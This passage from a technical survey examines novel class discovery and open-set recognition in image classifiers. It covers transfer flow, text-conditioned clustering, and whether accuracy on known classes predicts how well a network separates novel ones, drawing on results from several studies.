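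A simplified calculation, with invented weights, shows how one labelled object can change the result:

1. The unlabelled objects are a red cube, a red sphere, a blue cube and a blue sphere. Each has a weight of 1 with itself, 0.3 with the object of the same shape and 0.2 with the object of the same colour.
2. The pattern "cubes against spheres" has a strength of 1 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1. The pattern "red against blue" has a strength of 1 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.9.
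3. Add a labelled grey cylinder with a weight of 1.5 with itself and 0 with everything else. Feature vectors of three numbers keep one pattern for the cylinder, one shared by all the unlabelled objects, and shape. They contain nothing about colour.
4. Make the cylinder red instead, with a weight of 0.2 with each red object. The strongest pattern that separates red from blue now has a strength of 1.73 and the next 1.34, so both rank above shape. The three numbers now distinguish colour as well as shape.

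Sun and colleagues show that known classes can reduce a linear probe's error on the novel classes, even to zero, if the features of the known images cover what training on the unlabelled images alone would miss. The result does not extend to clustering without labels.

In experiments mostly on synthetic images, *How many classes do we need to see for novel class discovery?* (2025) found that adding known classes had diminishing returns, with performance levelling off after a certain number.

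### Assumptions that make discovery possible

Chi, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Meta Discovery*, set out formal conditions under which known classes can help. They measure how badly a grouping mixes its clusters by the largest overlap between any two:

$$\tau = \max_{i \neq j} P(R_i \cap R_j)$$

Here $R_i$ is the region that inputs from cluster $i$ can occupy, and $P$ is the probability that an input falls in the overlap. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

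1. The known and novel classes are different, and their inputs do not overlap.
2. Some grouping separates the known inputs at least partly, and some grouping does so for the novel ones.
3. For each of the two sets, some way of computing short feature vectors preserves that separation.
4. At least one way of computing feature vectors works for both sets.

If all four assumptions hold, minimising the sum of the known and novel overlaps gives features that separate the novel classes as well as the assumptions allow. If the minimum overlap for the novel classes is zero, perfect clustering is possible in theory. If the fourth assumption fails, the known classes make the features worse for the novel ones under some further conditions. For example, labelled animals may not help much to sort cars. Chi and colleagues argue that known and novel classes are more likely to share features if they come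 from the same place, as when a botanist collects familiar and unfamiliar plants on one trip.

The theorem does not remove the ambiguity, because the sum to be minimised includes the true grouping of the novel inputs, which a real system does not have. Several groupings may also satisfy the assumptions. On Clevr-4, for example, features that represent both colour and shape would allow perfect clustering by either, so the labels or the user would still have to determine which one to use.

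### Transfer flow

Li, Otholt and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Knowledge May Hurt Novel Class Discovery Performance*, propose *transfer flow* to measure how much the known and novel classes have in common, which Chi and colleagues do not measure. They train a classifier on the known classes and apply it to each novel image, which gives a list $p$ of probabilities, one for each known class. Transfer flow is high if these lists differ between novel classes.

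For novel classes $a$ and $b$, the difference is the squared *maximum mean discrepancy*:

$$\text{MMD}^2_{ab} = \mathbb{E}[K(p_a, p_a')] + \mathbb{E}[K(p_b, p_b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[K(p_a, p_b)]$$

The function $K$ measures the similarity of two lists, and $p_a$ and $p_a'$ belong to two random images of class $a$. The first two terms give the similarity within each class, and the last subtracts the similarity between them. Transfer flow adds up these differences, weighted by the shares $q_a$ and $q_b$ of novel images in each class:

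$$\text{T-Flow} = \sum_{a \neq b} q_a\, q_b\, \text{MMD}^2_{ab}$$

Suppose the known classes are pineapples and strawberries, and the novel classes are pears and jackfruit in equal numbers. The classifier gives every pear a probability of 0.1 for pineapple and 0.9 for strawberry, and every jackfruit the reverse. With $K = \exp(-\lVert p - p' \rVert^2/2)$, the similarity is 1 within each novel class and 0.527 between them, so the squared discrepancy is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.527 ≈ 0.95. Transfer flow counts the pair in both orders, each with a weight of 0.25, which gives 0.47. If every pear and jackfruit got probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, transfer flow would be 0.

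A transfer flow of 0 means that the probabilities contain no information about the novel classes, but a positive value doesn't show where the information comes from. For example, if all the pears were on grass and all the jackfruit on tables, a classifier that relied on the background could also have a high transfer flow.

To vary similarity, Li and colleagues used 30 broad ImageNet groups, such as fruit, with eight classes each. They divided the groups into two halves and took two classes from each group as novel. The known classes came from the same half (high similarity), the other half (low) or a mixture of both (medium). They then compared ordinary training with a version that used the same images but replaced the known labels with labels the system generated itself. These are the results for UNO, the best of their discovery methods, with accuracy on novel classes in per cent:

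| Novel classes from | Similarity | Transfer flow | With known labels | Without known labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | High | 0.71 | 83.9 | 79.6 |
| First half | Medium | 0.54 | 81.0 | 79.7 |
| First half | Low | 0.36 | 77.2 | 80.3 |
| Second half | High | 0.72 | 88.4 | 89.2 |
| Second half | Medium | 0.50 | 82.0 | 85.2 |
| Second half | Low | 0.33 | 77.5 | 85.3 |

With labels, accuracy fell as similarity fell in both halves. At low similarity, removing the labels raised accuracy by 3.1 and 7.8 points. Labels clearly helped only at high similarity in the first half. Two other methods, RankStats and NCL, did better without labels at every level of similarity, but on a random division of CIFAR-100, labels improved NCL by 2.5 points.

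This is good evidence that labels from unrelated classes can hurt. They may make the network concentrate on differences that matter only for the known classes. The experiments don't show whether the features lost information about the novel classes or merely gave more weight to other information.

At low similarity, Li and colleagues got the best accuracy by combining the two kinds of labels, with a weight of 0.25 on the true labels and 0.75 on the generated ones. Accuracy was 2 to 3 points higher than with either kind alone.

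Transfer flow needs the true labels of the novel images, so Li and colleagues also propose a *pseudo* version that uses clusters instead. They computed it for supervised and self-supervised features in the six settings above. The features with the higher value also had the higher accuracy in four settings, and in the other two the accuracies differed by less than 1.5 points. But the pseudo version measures only how distinct the clusters are, so it would probably give DINOv2's shape clusters a high value even if the user wanted colours.

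### Stating the criterion in words

A user can also specify the criterion in text. *Federated Dataset Simulation* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses a vision-language model and a language model to sort images by such a criterion. On Clevr-4, the pipeline produced four groupings, and each agreed mainly with the intended one. The AMI with the intended grouping was 277 times the AMI with the next-best grouping for shape, 34 times for colour, 21 times for count and 8.5 times for texture. These ratios show that the pipeline followed the instruction, but they do not measure how accurate each grouping was.

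Another approach is to reshape existing feature vectors. Fioresi, Caba Heilbron and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Embedding Spaces with Text-Conditioned Transformations*, trained a small network that takes the name of a property, such as "colour", and outputs a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$. Every CLIP vector $v$ then becomes

$$v' = Wv + b$$

The matrix can stretch directions that carry colour and shrink others, so k-means gives different clusters for different words. Average accuracy rose from 48.8% to 73.0% on Clevr-4 and from 65.2% to 80.0% on the Stanford 40 groupings. The size of the gain on Clevr-4 is uncertain, because the starting accuracy was 32.2% in another experiment in the paper.

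The small network had learned from labels for the same properties, so these gains don show how well the method handles novel classes. For a more relevant test, the researchers left one colour at a time out of training, then used an image of that colour as a query and measured how highly other images of the same colour ranked, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average score was 22.9 for the original vectors, 58.0 for the transformed ones and 93.9 when training had included the colour. Results varied widely by colour. The score rose from 28.6 to 91.9 for green but only from 26.5 to 32.6 for cyan, which the method separated poorly from blue.

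In *CIM-Embed*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave the encoder the instruction as input. They trained it with a supervised contrastive loss in which two products can match under one instruction but not another. A red and a blue wooden cup match by material but not by colour. On 449 sorting tasks with products from 50 categories left out of training, the average NMI was 0.95, compared with 0.53 for the best general-purpose encoder. However, many of the colours and materials had probably appeared in training.

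Xu and colleagues also tested whether the encoder responds to the instruction or produces better clusters regardless of it. They kept the Clevr-4 images and clustering settings fixed and changed only the text. The correct instruction raised NMI by 0.57 over no instruction and by 0.59 over instructions for the other properties. The clusters also improved on a set of natural photographs, but changing the instruction had a weaker and less consistent effect. A higher score for one grouping therefore does not by itself show that a system can switch between groupings.

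*Open Ad-hoc Categorization with Contextualized Feature Learning* (2025) includes a stricter measure that covers all the groupings of an image at once. In the Stanford collection, only 128 photographs have labels for action, location and mood, and 17 of these belong to novel classes in all three, so the measure provides little evidence about novel classes there.

Some discovery methods use words for individual attributes instead of one overall criterion. *Explainable Novel Category Discovery in Semantic Concept Space* (2026) proposes basing every class prediction on scores for concepts that people can understand. This would make it easier to check whether a cluster depends on, for example, background or body shape.

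Attributes can also introduce errors. In *Attribute-Evidence Learning with Multimodal Prompt for Generalized Category Discovery*, Zhang, Teng and colleagues (2026) examined an earlier method that compares each whole image with phrases such as "red breast". Red in the background can then count as evidence for a red-breasted bird. When the method misclassified images of novel classes, the chosen attributes supported the wrong answer for 65% of the bird images and 54% of the car images. Some of these attributes may have accurately described a bird that resembles another species, so the figures don't show that attributes caused all these errors. But when Zhang and colleagues simply added attributes to a method that used only class names, accuracy on novel classes did not consistently improve and sometimes fell. Their system looks for each attribute in the patches that show the object, to reduce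 the influence of the background.

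## Does accuracy on known classes predict separation of novel ones?

Accuracy on known classes is easy to measure because it requires only labelled images of those classes. If it also predicted how well a network separates novel classes, researchers could improve separation by improving accuracy. More accurate networks tend to be better at telling novel inputs from known ones, at least up to a point. It is much less clear whether they are better at telling several novel classes apart, and some changes that raise accuracy make those classes harder to separate.

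### Better classifiers are often better detectors

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that classifiers with higher accuracy on known classes also tended to be better at detecting novel ones. One might have expected a very accurate classifier to have overfitted to its known classes and to handle novel ones badly. They trained a small convolutional network on some classes of an image collection and kept the others as novel. For example, they split CIFAR-10 into six known and four novel classes, and TinyImageNet into 20 known and 180 novel. Across five such tests and three training methods, accuracy on the known classes had a correlation of 0.95 with the AUROC for detecting the novel ones.

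Much of that correlation could come from differences in difficulty between the datasets. Classifying known classes and rejecting novel ones are both easy with handwritten digits and both hard with TinyImageNet. Pooling the datasets would therefore give a high correlation even if better classifiers were no better at detecting novel classes within any single dataset.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They kept to TinyImageNet and improved the training step by step, always scoring novelty by the maximum logit:

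| Training, each row adding to the one above | Accuracy on known classes (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 rounds, simple image alterations | 64.3 | 0.696 |
| 200 rounds, better learning-rate schedule | 77.7 | 0.748 |
| Stronger image alterations | 79.8 | 0.766 |
| 600 rounds | 82.5 | 0.782 |
| Gradual start to training | 82.5 | 0.784 |
| Label smoothing | 84.2 | 0.830 |
| Five networks combined | 85.3 | 0.840 |

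Accuracy and AUROC rose together, but not at a fixed rate. The longer training and new schedule in the second row added 13.4 points of accuracy and 0.052 of AUROC. *Label smoothing*, which trains the network to give the correct class a probability below 1 and divide the rest among the other classes, added only 1.7 points of accuracy but 0.046 of AUROC. Accuracy is therefore a rough guide to how much a change in training will help detection.

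Accuracy on known classes and separation of novel ones were also linked on ImageNet, where Vaze and colleagues compared published networks of many designs. They chose 1,000 novel classes close in meaning to the known ones and another 1,000 that were more distant. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.88 for the close classes and 0.63 for the distant ones. Among five ResNets of different depths, it was at least 0.99 for both sets.

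The length of the feature vectors may be part of the explanation. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, training lengthened the vectors of known images much more than those of novel images, which fits the familiarity hypothesis. When the vectors had two dimensions, accuracy rose from 77.4% to 95.4% between rounds 15 and 200, and AUROC rose from 0.797 to 0.913.

Another part is simple arithmetic. A network is often unsure about the known images it gets wrong, so a detector based on confidence mistakes them for novel ones. If the network classifies a share $a$ of the known images correctly, the overall AUROC is

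$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot A_{\text{correct}} + (1-a) \cdot A_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $A_{\text{correct}}$ and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ are the AUROCs for separating novel images from correctly and wrongly classified known images. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, measured these for the maximum softmax probability and got averages of 0.907 and 0.677. With those values, raising accuracy from 70% to 80% lifts the overall AUROC from 0.838 to 0.861, even if the network becomes no better at separating either group from novel images. For GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from many layers, both values were 0.897, so accuracy has no such automatic effect.

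Vaze and colleagues also trained on 100 bird species and sorted 100 others by how many visible attributes, such as bill shape and breast colour, they shared with the known ones. Because ImageNet contains birds, they started from a network pretrained without labels on photographs of places. After training, its accuracy on the known species was 86.2%, and the maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.883 for the least similar novel species and 0.793 for the others. A network trained with ARPL, a method designed for open-set recognition, had almost the same accuracy, 85.9%, but lower AUROCs of 0.835 and 0.755.

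### The trend fades among accurate networks

Later studies tested the link on far more networks. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, compared 525 ImageNet classifiers. They took novel classes from ImageNet-21k, the larger collection that includes the 1,000 known classes, and removed any that contained a known class or formed part of one. For each network, they ranked the novel classes by how confidently the network mistook them for known ones, then used the ranking to test it at 11 levels of difficulty.

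The rank correlation between accuracy and average AUROC was 0.65. Among the most accurate fifth of the networks, it was only 0.34 to 0.43. Some of this drop is expected, because correlations usually shrink when the range of accuracies narrows. But someone choosing a network today would probably choose among the accurate ones, where accuracy is a weaker predictor of detection.

Even the best networks confused novel classes with known ones that look similar. The monarch butterfly is a known ImageNet class, and the viceroy is a different species with nearly the same markings. Every network in the study classified more than half of the viceroy photographs as monarchs.

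The 525 networks differed in design and size as well as in training. Krumpl and colleagues removed the differences in design and size by comparing 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet. They tested each network with 21 detectors on eight out-of-distribution image datasets. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 among networks up to the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy of 76.2%, and −0.08 among more accurate networks.

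Neither half of this result is very strong. Most of the less accurate networks came from adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, so the rise may partly reflect that method. The fall is so slight that accuracy had almost no predictive value above the baseline. The choice of detector also mattered a lot, as some got much worse on the more accurate networks while others hardly changed. The particular pairing of network and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC.

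Mixup is a training method that can raise accuracy but harm detection. It blends pairs of images and their labels, which teaches the network to divide its confidence between two classes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) compares a ResNet-18 trained with and without mixup. On CIFAR-10, mixup raised accuracy from 95.5% to 95.8%, but the average AUROC of the maximum logit fell from 0.944 to 0.866 on images from six quite different collections. Detection did not suffer in four tests with held-out classes, where the average AUROC rose slightly, from 0.903 to 0.907.

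Wang and colleagues conclude that detection improves with accuracy on small datasets and worsens with it on large ones. Their comparison covers only a few training methods, and some of their CIFAR-10 figures don't fit this pattern. With the maximum logit as the detection score, ordinary training had the highest accuracy of three methods, 95.5%, but the lowest AUROC, 0.944. Training with outside images as examples of novelty had a lower accuracy, 94.2%, but an AUROC of 0.986.

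### Fifteen known classes and five flowers

These studies all measured whether novel inputs can be told from known ones, whereas Dyballa and colleagues tested whether novel classes can be told from one another. They took six networks pretrained on ImageNet classification and fine-tuned them on 15 classes of CIFAR-100. They then fed in images of five other classes: sunflowers, tulips, orchids, poppies and roses. They ran k-means on each layer's feature vectors, computed NMI, and reported the best layer's score.

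They repeated the experiment with Chinese calligraphy, where a class consists of characters drawn by one calligrapher. Again 15 classes were known and five novel. The table gives accuracy on known classes, NMI for known and novel classes, and the accuracy of a linear probe on the novel ones:

| Network | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | NMI, known / novel | Probe, novel (%) | Calligraphy accuracy (%) | NMI, known / novel | Probe, novel (%) |
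|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 97 | 0.84 / 0.26 | 90 | 98 | 0.97 / 0.68 | 97 |
| Swin | 95 | 0.71 / 0.04 | 67 | 99 | 0.80 / 0.59 | 93 |
| PViT | 92 | 0.76 / 0.21 | 82 | 98 | 0.95 / 0.76 | 95 |
| CvT | 95 | 0.78 / 0.15 | 80 | 99 | 0.94 / 0.63 | 96 |
| PoolFormer | 93 | 0.75 / 0.22 | 83 | 99 | 0.94 / 0.78 | 96 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 95 | 0.79 / 0.15 | 80 | 99 | 0.93 / 0.50 | 96 |

ViT, a standard vision transformer, was the most accurate network on CIFAR-100 and also had the best flower clusters. Swin, a transformer that compares patches within small windows of the image, was only two points less accurate, but its flower clusters were barely better than random. Across the six networks, the correlation between accuracy and novel NMI was −0.05. On calligraphy, four networks had 99% accuracy, but their novel NMI ranged from 0.50 to 0.78.

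A correlation near zero is weak evidence of no relationship when it comes from six networks with accuracies between 92% and 97%. An untrained network would presumably do badly on both measures, so accuracy and the clustering of novel classes must be linked to some degree over a wider range. The Yale results do show that networks with the same high accuracy can differ greatly in how well they cluster novel classes.

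The earlier version of the study, by Gerritz and colleagues, tested the same six networks and a ResNet-50, which gives some idea of how stable the calligraphy scores are. PoolFormer, PViT and ViT ranked first, second and third in both versions, and their scores changed by no more than 0.02. ConvNeXt V2 scored 0.63 in the earlier version and 0.50 in the later one, so small differences in the middle of the ranking mean little. The ResNet-50 had 95% accuracy and Swin had 98%, but both had an NMI of 0.62.

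### How large is the gap between probe and clusters?

ViT's probe accuracy of 0.90 on the flowers looks much better than its NMI of 0.26, but the two numbers are on different scales. Suppose there are $K$ equally large classes, each cluster contains a share $p$ of its matching class, and the errors are spread evenly over the other classes. Then

$$\text{NMI} = 1 - \frac{-p \ln p - (1-p) \ln \frac{1-p}{K-1}}{\ln K}$$

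With five classes and errors spread evenly among the wrong clusters, an NMI of 0.26 corresponds to about 62% of images in the right cluster, and 0.04 to about 35%, compared with 20% for guessing. Real errors are rarely so even, so these conversions are rough. By this estimate, ViT goes from 62% with k-means to 90% with a probe, and Swin from 35% to 67%. The gap between k-means and the probe is still large, but much smaller than it appears from the raw scores.

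The gap shows that the feature vectors contained information about the flowers that k-means did not find. As with the parallel lines, a classifier trained on labels can use a difference that accounts for little of the total spread. ViT's features would be quite good for someone with 500 labelled flower photographs, but much less useful for someone with none.

Probe accuracy may be high because the networks already had the necessary information from ImageNet, or because the probe relied on something as simple as colour, since sunflowers are usually yellow and poppies usually red. High accuracy therefore does not show that the networks learned to recognise flowers from the 15 known classes. A low NMI also does not prove that training damaged the features, because k-means may have grouped the flowers by colour or background rather than by class.

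The comparison between known and novel NMI has a similar weakness. Training pulled only the known classes into clusters, so they would have higher NMI even in a network that had lost no information about flowers.

The choice of classes may also have widened the CIFAR-100 gap. All five novel classes were flowers, which resemble one another more than most pairs of CIFAR-100 classes do. Dyballa and colleagues trained each network three times and averaged the results, which reduces the effect of chance in training but not of choosing flowers. Swapping the classes so that flowers were known would give a fairer comparison and show whether the gap remained. The calligraphy test is less open to this objection because all its classes are of the same kind. Its gap between known and novel classes was smaller but still present in all six networks.

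The Yale nearest-neighbour scores seem to reverse the result. On CIFAR-100, an average of 20% of an image's neighbours in ViT's features shared its class when the classes were known, compared with 36% when they were novel. Chance levels explain part of this, because random neighbours would match 7% of the time with the 15 known classes and 20% with the five novel ones.

A neighbour score of 20% for the known classes is hard to reconcile with their NMI of 0.84. If the number of neighbours equalled the number of images per class, clusters this tight should have scored much higher. The researchers may have counted more neighbours than each known class had images. With five times as many, even perfect clusters could score at most 20%, and five of the six networks scored 19% or 20%. The known and novel neighbour scores are therefore not comparable, though each set can still be used to compare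 networks.

On the flowers, NMI and probe accuracy ranked the six networks in the same order. On calligraphy the rankings differed, but all the probes were between 93% and 97% accurate, so probe accuracy barely distinguished the networks.

### Why the best layer is often not the last

The Yale scores come from each network's best layer, which was often not the last. ViT separated novel classes best within the first third of the network, PViT and PoolFormer at intermediate layers, and Swin only at its final stage. The curves of separation by layer had similar shapes for flowers and calligraphy, which suggests that a network's design largely determines where novel classes separate best.

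The researchers used the true classes to pick the best layer, which someone with only unlabelled photographs could not do. That person could instead pick the layer using another collection that has labels. The similar curves suggest this might work, but two collections are not much evidence.

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *The Tunnel Effect* of why later layers can be worse. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and fitted a linear probe for the known classes at every layer. The probe reached 95% of the final accuracy at layer 7 of 19 in a VGG-19 and at layer 20 of 34 in a ResNet-34. The early layers, which they call the *extractor*, make the known classes separable. The remaining layers, the *tunnel*, mostly compress the resulting representation. In the VGG-19's tunnel, each class shrank towards its centre, the centres moved apart, and the number of directions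 in use fell to roughly the number of known classes.

The researchers then fitted probes for ten CIFAR-100 classes the network had not been trained on. In most of their experiments, probe accuracy on these classes peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and fell inside the tunnel. Once the known classes are separable, the training loss does not require the remaining layers to preserve other differences.

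The length of the tunnel depended on the task and the network:

- Training on fewer classes made the tunnel longer, and accuracy on outside classes began to fall at an earlier layer.
- The number of training images seemed to matter little. A VGG-19 trained on CINIC-10, which has ten classes but several times as many images as CIFAR-10, had a tunnel of the same length.
- Adding layers to a simple fully connected network lengthened only the tunnel. The extractor still ended at the fourth layer.

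The tunnel is not useless for the known classes. When Masarczyk and colleagues reset its weights to their values before training, accuracy dropped sharply.

A long tunnel would fit ViT's early peak, since the Yale networks were trained further on only 15 classes, but it does not fit Swin, whose last stage was best. The tunnel experiments used networks trained from scratch, and pretrained transformers may behave differently. Swin's design could also matter, because its early layers compare only nearby patches and so may not represent whole flowers, whereas ViT can compare any two patches even in its first layer.

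### Losses that raise accuracy and transfer worse

The Yale networks differed in design, so it is hard to say what caused their different scores. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) kept the design fixed and varied the loss. They trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each of nine losses, then used the frozen features to classify images from eight other datasets.

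They also measured how tightly the known classes clustered:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar{d}_{\text{within}}}{\bar{d}_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $\bar{d}_{\text{within}}$ is the average cosine distance between images of the same class, and $\bar{d}_{\text{total}}$ is the average over all images, with every class weighted equally. If each class shrinks to a point, $R^2$ is 1. These are the results for five of the losses, with accuracy on Birdsnap, a collection of bird species, as the example of transfer:

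| Loss | ImageNet accuracy (%) | $R^2$ | Birds, linear probe (%) | Birds, nearest neighbours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.349 | 55.4 | 38.4 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 53.6 | 39.2 |
| Dropout | 77.5 | 0.461 | 53.6 | 38.1 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 45.4 | 28.8 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 21.8 | 13.8 |

Of the nine losses, ordinary cross-entropy had the lowest accuracy on ImageNet but the highest probe accuracy on birds. Cosine softmax, which computes logits from the angle between the feature vector and the class weights, was 0.9 points more accurate than cross-entropy on ImageNet and 10 points less accurate on birds. Across all nine losses, $R^2$ had a rank correlation of −0.93 with average probe accuracy on the eight collections.

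Adjusting the temperature of the cosine softmax changes the tightness of the classes gradually. The loss divides each cosine by the temperature before applying softmax. Suppose an image's cosine with the correct class is 0.05 higher than with the only other class. At a temperature of 0.01, the correct class gets a probability of 0.99, so the loss barely pulls the image closer. At 0.08 the probability is only 0.65, and the loss keeps pulling. Raising the temperature from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6%, but $R^2$ rose from 0.562 to 0.770 and probe accuracy on birds fell from 50.3% to 35.5%.

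The choice of loss mainly affected the last few layers. When Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on each new collection, average accuracy was between 85.1% and 86.4% for every loss. The damage therefore matters mostly to people who use the final features without further training, for example to cluster them.

### Different separations, different answers

The evidence that accuracy predicts separation comes from AUROC, which measures how well a network separates novel inputs from known ones, while the evidence against it comes from clustering and probes, which measure how well the network separates novel classes from one another. Both findings can hold for the same network, because an encoder can map several novel classes to one point far from the known classes.

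Label smoothing may affect the two separations differently. In Vaze and colleagues' experiment, it raised the AUROC on TinyImageNet from 0.784 to 0.830, but in Kornblith and colleagues' ImageNet networks, it lowered probe accuracy on seven of the eight other datasets. The two experiments used different networks and images, so this comparison is only suggestive. Harun and colleagues measured both separations in the same networks and found that the more collapsed layers were usually better for detection and worse for transfer.

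The kind of separation measured does not fully explain the disagreement, because accuracy also predicts detection poorly among accurate networks. The studies also differed in the range of accuracies they covered. The TinyImageNet experiment covered 21 points, from 64% to 85%, while the six Yale networks covered five points on CIFAR-100 and one on calligraphy. A study that measured both AUROC and clustering on the same held-out classes, in networks with a wide range of accuracies, would show how much each difference contributes to the disagreement.

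### Classes the network has already seen

Many tests treat a class as novel if it was missing from the last stage of training, even though the network may have learned it earlier. Vaze and colleagues noticed this problem when one vision transformer detected novel ImageNet classes better than its accuracy on known classes predicted. The model had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which includes the classes they used as novel.

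The same problem may affect the Yale comparison. ImageNet-21k includes many kinds of flower, and developers often pretrain ViT on it before training on the usual 1,000 classes. If the Yale ViT was pretrained this way, it may have already trained on labeled images of some of the "novel" flowers. That would help explain why it ranked first on flowers but only third on calligraphy, which does not appear in ImageNet.

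Galil and colleagues compared pairs of networks with the same design, one pretrained on ImageNet-21k and one not, and found that pretraining improved detection of novel classes on average. But all their novel classes came from ImageNet-21k, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better features in general and how much came from the pretrained networks having already seen those classes.

*GradPCA* (2025) reports the opposite pattern. Every detector it tested was worse at detecting novel inputs when it used a network pretrained on ImageNet-21k than when it used one trained only on ImageNet, although the two networks had similar accuracy. Accuracy failed to predict detection here too, but this comparison is less controlled because the pretrained network had 101 layers and the other had 50.

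Overlap between training and test classes can also make tight clusters look better for novel classes than they are. In linear-probe tests by Kornblith and colleagues, label smoothing beat ordinary cross-entropy on only one dataset, a set of 37 cat and dog breeds. ImageNet has classes for 25 of them. Label smoothing pulls each known class into a tighter cluster, which helps when most of the "new" classes are already known.

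The distinction between known and novel classes barely applies to the largest encoders. CLIP, for example, learned from web captions that probably named most of the classes in the usual tests. Its best version detected novel ImageNet classes better than 96% of the other networks that Galil and colleagues tested, without any training on ImageNet labels. Wang and colleagues found that CLIP followed the relationship they had fitted to other networks only when they trained a linear classifier on its frozen features.

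Results for DINOv2 again depend on the kind of separation and on the classes. In the 2026 tests on narrow datasets, it was far better at rejecting images from other domains than at rejecting held-out classes from the same domain, and k-means on its features grouped bird species much more accurately than car models. The bird result may overstate how well DINOv2 separates novel classes, because its training images overlap with the usual test collections.
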